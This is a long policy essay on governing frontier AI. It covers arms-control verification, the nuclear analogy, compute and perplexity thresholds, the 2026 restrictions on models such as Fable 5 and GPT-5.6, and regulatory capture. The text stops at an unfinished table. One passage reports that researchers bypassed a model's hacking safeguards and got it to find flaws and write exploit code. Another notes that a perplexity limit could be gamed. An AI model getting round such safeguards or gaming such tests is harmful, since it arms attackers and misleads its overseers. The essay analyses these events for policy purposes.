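They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

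The superpowers tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. By 1984, armies and businesses relied so heavily on satellites that the Reagan administration thought inspections might reveal too much.

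Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would be hidden in the system's code, and a government that opened the code to inspectors might expose weaknesses in its other weapons and in its companies' products. They suggest that governments limit others' use of AI instead of their possession of it.

Their prediction goes beyond their evidence. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors and supporting technologies such as cryptography, and AI resembles these at least as closely as it resembles a missile. They also count the lack of any agreement limiting motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, but they record no attempt to reach one.

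The theory also concerns treaties between rival states. A government that inspects its own companies has much less reason to worry about what its inspectors learn, so the dead zone is not an argument against domestic licences. Even rivals can avoid having to recognise military uses if they limit an activity whatever its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed this for uranium enrichment in 1946. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would work the same way, because inspectors would only have to show that a run was too large. The cap would sacrifice many more civilian uses than a limit on enrichment, though, because it would also stop large runs meant for medicine or business.

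### The argument over the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works largely agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology: it is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima.

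Hatz argues that a comparison can be instructive even if the technologies are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. It can also warn against mistakes. One work, for example, attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. A comparison can make radical ideas respectable by showing that serious people once proposed equally radical ones, such as having an international body own the world's uranium mines. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

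Her selection probably favours this conclusion. She left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging much with nuclear history or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. These may have included some of the sharpest criticism. Respectable ideas can also be unworkable, as the Baruch Plan was.

The critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that suppliers can withhold as reliably as enriched uranium or plutonium. And even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

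The last difference partly helps the case for control. Nuclear controls fail badly if one more country builds a bomb, but AI controls that keep a rival a year behind achieve something even if the rival still has AI. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay rivals, but doubt that the controls can stop AI from spreading.

In the Chatham House article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI can't be inspected as nuclear material is. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but software leaves no such traces. Afina and Lewis still support control, and recommend staged releases, audits and risk assessments like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. That would be stricter than the European and state AI laws now in force.

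They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The hacking tests of 2026 have since shown that models have some dangerous abilities, though not that they threaten humanity's survival.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contrasts the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology with AI, where a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. It exaggerates how clear the nuclear line is, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. For that reason, Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. But nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody has an equally good measure of how close a model is to being dangerous.

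Klyman and Piliero also point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Non-proliferation treaties bind governments, so governments would have to impose any AI treaty on companies, which may resist it.

### Fewer suppliers than uranium has

Belfield answers these critics by pointing to hardware. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and 16 co-authors (2024) argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. The chip supply chain is also extremely concentrated. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* reports that only one to three companies work at some of its steps. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.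 In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres were only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a government could control them without regulating ordinary electronics.

These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn expected the concentration to be temporary, but it has persisted for almost 18 months since their essay, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also finds few suppliers and high barriers to entry at each level of AI computing. It treats this as a possible competition problem, so the concentration that helps inspectors may also harm customers.

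However, having few suppliers makes it easier to decide who gets new chips but doesn't make it easier to find chips already sold. According to Epoch AI, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, even though a single company designed most of the chips. As Hatz notes, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

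### A threshold that keeps moving

Nuclear inspectors use fixed "significant quantities", such as 8 kg of plutonium. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, observes that a significant quantity of computing power will always keep changing, because better algorithms reduce the amount a developer needs. Some critics say modern bomb designs justify cutting the plutonium figure to an eighth. If AI developers become six times as efficient each year, the computing power they need will fall to an eighth in about 14 months.

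The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The table applies it to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It assumes a 90-day run on H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
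| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years, the run would be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A Chinese company renting about 760 H100s abroad, just under the American limit on remote access, could finish it in three and a half months instead of more than ten years. The rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, 3,600 chips would be enough after two years.

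A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers, many with models less capable than those already on the market.

Supporters of thresholds reasonably answer that the most capable models of any year should still need the most computing power. Kaplan's figures weaken this argument, because some of the Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. backslashN quotes his remark that many took "considerably less", and adds that the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so many of these models presumably don't count. Anthropic may still be covered if its largest models exceeded the limit. Kaplan also says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Claude models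 needed, so a regulator would have to see the developer's own records.

Some plans for international agreements depend on the same assumption. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a few hundred chips become enough to exploit these advances, publishing them would help people whom nobody is watching.

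Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for the experiments that make the final training run cheaper. A rule that counted all the computing power a company uses for research would therefore stay effective for longer than a rule about the size of a single training run. It would also be harder to enforce, because companies can switch the same chips between serving customers and running experiments.

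### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text, which reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. The measurement works like this:

1. A tester gives the raw model a text it hasn't seen before.
2. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
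3. The tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
4. The average of −ln *p* over the whole text is the log-perplexity, or loss. A lower number means better prediction.

A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

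overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave the right token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the mathematical one. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany very large changes in what models can do.

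The score has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer at 0.76 would take more than three years to reach a limit of 0.69 at the older rate, but about five months at the newer one. Governments would then have little time to agree on what should happen when a developer reaches the limit.

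In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration.

Kaplan agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

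*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of capability gains that perplexity misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies would invent better training methods while they waited, which they could all use as soon as the limit rose.

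A developer could cheat on the test by training on text that closely resembles it. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which helps keep the test out of the training data, but its competitors can't use that test unless OpenAI shows them the code. An international limit would need a secret text held by someone all the developers trusted. Inspectors could test only the models they knew about, so they would still have to monitor chips to find the rest. Perplexity would be more useful alongside other measures, such as tests of finished models, than as a replacement for them.

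### Control of training, of weights and of use

Governments can supervise frontier training more easily than any other part of AI, because it still requires large data centres and chips from a few suppliers. The United States could require its own companies to report their training runs now. Supervision abroad would be harder, but according to one of the studies in Hatz's review, inspectors could do it if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Epoch AI expects a shortage of memory to limit Huawei until about 2028, so the suppliers will probably keep their leverage for at least another year or two.

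That leverage can slow progress at the frontier, but it can't keep an existing ability scarce for long. Under the table's assumptions, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could perform about 20 runs of 10^26 operations at once, if gathered together. Two years later, a few hundred chips might be enough for one equivalent run. Governments would therefore have to focus on new abilities and accept that older ones will spread.

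Controlling a model's weights works only until somebody steals or publishes them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Companies can protect weights from most criminals, but probably not from a determined major state. Even with perfect security, an ability would stay exclusive only until an open model matched it, which in hacking has recently taken four to seven months. The delay would be longer if every developer near the frontier agreed to keep its weights private, but the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models would have to agree too.

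Control of use doesn't expire in the same way. Nobody can close the account of someone who runs an open model at home, but the police can still prosecute that person for a crime. Klyman and Piliero recommend that governments make promises to each other about their behaviour. A 1972 agreement, for example, restricts dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships without limiting the ships themselves. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, although both kept the ability to do it. Three years later, American officials accused China of breaking that promise.

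Vaynman and Volpe admit that, with such promises, other governments can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for stolen trade secrets, but a pathogen could spread around the world before anyone knew who had made it.

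## What happened when access to AI models was restricted in 2026

Until 2026, people debating restrictions on AI models had to take most of their evidence from uranium, viruses and encryption. That year AI companies and the US government restricted access to several models, and in December two companies withheld something their models had discovered. The table shows who made each decision and what anyone shut out could do about it.

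| Restriction | Who decided | Legal basis | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | None needed; companies may choose their customers | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Export control law, on a disputed reading | None offered; a customer sued |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request | None; officially voluntary | None |
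| Cryptographic weaknesses, December | Anthropic and OpenAI, after telling the government | None made public | None |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

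One of the first flaws the model found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. By late May, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

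Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In an early count, the security company VulnCheck found only one published flaw explicitly credited to Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) gives newer figures, which cover all its models. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent.

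Each of those fixes closed a hole that an attacker might have used, so the programme probably prevented some harm. It is less clear how much the restriction itself contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, was publicly available by mid-June. Glasswing's members therefore had at most about two months' head start, although OpenAI's safeguards may have made GPT-5.5 harder to misuse.

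Few of the first members came from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join, partly to fill these gaps. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those organisations and researchers.

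Anthropic's own results suggest that organisations that maintain their own software lost most by not having access to Mythos. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Wider access to Mythos would probably have helped such organisations, but the volunteers would have received even more reports that they had no time to deal with.

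Altman mocked the programme as a bomb shelter for chosen customers. At least four of the launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) were investors in Anthropic, but they also maintain software that billions of people use, so almost any sensible list would have included them. In October Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join. This is fairer than inviting selected customers, though Anthropic still sets the conditions.

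### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump delayed an earlier version of his order on advanced AI, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials wanted 14 days; the signed order allows 30.

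The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days:

1. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
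4. The developer and the government together choose partners to receive the model early.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models. That doesn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and a later clause preserves the agencies' existing powers. Many commentators nevertheless took the wording as a promise that there would be no compulsory licence. The Commerce Department used one of its existing powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

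### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing members. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds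 of millions of users, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which said that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

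The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that it had asked eight other models to write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight had succeeded.

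If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak that Amazon reported added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials might still have feared that the jailbreak would unlock more dangerous abilities than those Amazon had tried. That fear would have been a reason to ask for a quick repair, or even a short suspension, but it was a poor reason to restrict access by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well.

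The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing body, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

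In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and included no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Whether answering a question is an export

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

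Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is hard to apply to ordinary civilian users in countries such as Canada.

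The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

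The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology, since a rival can train its own model on enough of them, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also reply that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That might justify a rule about dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

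Rozenshtein, who was more sympathetic, found the legal framework plausible on its face but wanted Congress to write proper standards. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The disputes over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article and Bernstein's encryption program ended similarly, with the government backing down before a higher court could rule on its powers.

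### What the shutdown cost

Most customers probably suffered only a disruption, because they could switch to Anthropic's older models. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool that might call the model, including tools that adopt the newest version automatically. Spencer Fane adds that many contracts provide for short or permanent failures, but not for an 18-day suspension.

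The order also hurt the government's aims. Some of the foreign employees it locked out were the kind of researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Allies had particular reason to be annoyed. Britain had helped test Fable 5, but three days after the release, British citizens could not use it. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "cartoonish" because the same government was willing to sell advanced chips to China. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) drew the same contrast with Canada. The restrictions were one reason for the review of its dependence on American models that Kahn reported in August.

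The shutdown suggests that export controls can work on a closed model without a physical chokepoint. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that they work only where such chokepoints exist. But every user depended on servers that Anthropic controlled, so a single letter to the company made the model unavailable worldwide in an evening. A letter from the American government could not do the same to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

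### GPT-5.6 and the charge of secret licensing

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before releasing it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company described this restriction as short-term. It released the model widely in July, after further talks.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. OpenAI's other customers had to wait a few weeks, but the chosen partners could prepare before everyone else had the model, and officials could look for problems without shutting down a product people already relied on. For both reasons, it was a better way to intervene than the order against Fable 5. But Axios doesn't report any specific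 danger that the review uncovered, so the review's benefit is hard to judge.

Critics said the country now had a licensing system that nobody had enacted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers needed government permission to release a frontier model. According to MEXC, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, called the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime", and Ball complained that the requirements "are always a secret".

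Evidence for that description came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. When a congressman asked him in July what would make the next company cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that normally precedes an export licence decision, and that the law didn't require it to.

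A company that hears this would be foolish to treat an official's request as optional. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence, because a company that is refused a licence can challenge the decision. OpenAI had no such decision to challenge, since it had received only a request and the White House said it had decided nothing.

Supporters can fairly answer that the process was new and that Congress had given officials nothing better. Officials also had few experts. CAISI was operating on $15 million a year, though the Institute for Progress estimated that it needed $84 million to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan. A small agency can study one or two models closely under an informal arrangement, but it would struggle to do so for every developer on a fixed timetable.

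There were also reasons to suspect favouritism. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking skills. This does not prove that the order was a punishment. But if the government had published a standard and issued a written decision, outsiders could have checked whether officials were treating Anthropic like any other company.

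### The September accord

On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to AI far beyond human ability.

The first deadlines came two months later. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are set.

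The accord is too new to have prevented any harm. It is more even-handed than the June letters, since all six companies face the same dates. But it is an agreement, not a statute, so a company could presumably withdraw, though few would want to risk the Commerce Department's reaction after what happened to Fable 5.

### The weaknesses that two companies kept secret

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They told the US government first. They have not named the methods or explained how to attack them. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half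 of 2027.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned methods now in use. The British agency also saw no immediate threat.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for Fable 5. In that case, eight other models could reproduce what Amazon had found, but nobody is known to have published these weaknesses. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, while replacing cryptography means changing machines all over the world. Researchers usually publish a software flaw 90 days after discovering it. Even if the 90 days were counted from the announcement instead, they would end on 5 March 2027, possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI have protected themselves.

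Secrecy also has drawbacks. A hospital or a small bank can't tell whether its systems are at risk, so it doesn't know how urgently to replace them. Investors had to guess at the risk, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply, though the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. The findings may not stay secret, because two companies made such discoveries separately and a third developer could do the same without telling anybody.

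It also matters who is told first. The NSA protects American networks, but it once benefited from the weak encryption that American companies sold abroad. Until foreign users can replace the affected methods, they have to trust the NSA not to exploit the weakness in the same way. A published date for disclosing the details would limit how long they have to do that.

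## Whether licensing and audits protect the largest AI companies

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal. A law on licences or audits could provide a standard and an appeals process. But the companies it covered would help to shape it, and critics such as Andreessen and Sacks expect them to do so in their own favour. Economists have studied that danger for more than fifty years.

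### How an industry acquires its own regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the best-known theory of how regulation comes to benefit the regulated industry in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and interest groups buy with votes and money. In his account, apart from subsidies, an industry most wants control over who may enter its market.

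The public usually loses this contest because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company could spend millions on lobbying and still profit.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the federal government, added moral campaigners to the theory. He called them and the businesses that profit from a law "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase Andreessen later borrowed. The two groups can get the law they both want without meeting. The theory also helps predict what form a rule will take. For example, an established factory owner would prefer strict technical standards for new factories to a pollution tax that every factory pays.

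In debates about AI, "capture" usually means that leading companies seek strict rules to keep others out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it more broadly, as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, a rule that helps large companies isn't capture if it does the public enough good. Capture can also occur when companies weaken a rule. The US aviation regulator, for instance, let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

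### What $20 million a year means to different companies

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain that even a well-meant rule can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs lawyers, security staff and an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.

Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, an invented figure. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The last column of the table adds an exemption like the one in California's SB 53, for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

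| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | None |
| $499 million | 4% | None |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Anthropic would probably pay more than a small company because it has more models to audit. But even if it paid ten times as much, the cost would be only 0.3 per cent of its revenue.

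The exemption removes the burden from start-ups but can discourage companies near the threshold from growing past it. A company with a 20 per cent profit margin makes $100 million on revenue of $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it pays $20 million for compliance and needs $600 million in revenue to make the same profit again. Until then, it would have been better off staying small. Some owners might sell to a larger competitor instead, which would increase concentration.

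A successful AI company would have this problem only briefly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and a company growing at that rate would go from $500 million to $600 million in less than a month. The threshold matters more to a slow-growing company.

Waiting for approval to release a model can cost a newcomer far more than an audit. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend $180 million during a six-month wait, while an established company could keep selling its older models. Requiring approval before release is therefore more likely than a yearly audit to protect the leaders, unless the law sets a short deadline for a decision.

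But both costs are small next to the billions of dollars that the leading developers spend on computing power. Saving $20 million on compliance would barely help a newcomer afford that much computing power.

### Airlines and two kinds of licence

The licensing of American airlines before 1978 is a classic example of licensing that protected established companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and it approved none.

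Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged about half as much as the big interstate airlines for trips of similar length. Good weather and busy routes explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

American airlines also needed a safety certificate from a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA judged whether an applicant could fly safely and did not consider whether the market had room for another airline. When Congress ended the board's control of routes and fares in 1978, it kept the safety rules. The number of airlines roughly doubled within about six years, and fatal accidents kept getting rarer.

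Safety licensing had therefore left room for airlines to compete, and the economic licence had been the barrier. But many of the new airlines later failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. Removing a legal barrier doesn't keep a market competitive if size brings other advantages, as it does in AI.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements from the technology industry concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU began to enforce in May 2018. Most websites use outside vendors for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors, and the GDPR made it legally riskier to share personal data with them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggested that this might favour the largest vendors because they can spend more on compliance and may have better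 products.

The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15 per cent for EU residents, while concentration among the vendors rose by 17 per cent. Concentration here is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. It would rise by about 17 per cent if four vendors with equal shares shifted to one with 43 per cent and three with 19 per cent.

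AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* names Google and Facebook as the winners. The overall harm to competition had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Other effects may have been more serious. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half.

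Large technology companies gained from GDPR, but they had lobbied hard to weaken it, so their gain doesn't show that they wanted it. Once it was in force, they could see the advantage. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later recommended GDPR as a template for regulating AI. However, GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, so it is a better guide to an AI law without exemptions for smaller companies than to the state laws now in force.

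### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 after criticism of their June draft. It would license the inspectors, not the developers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
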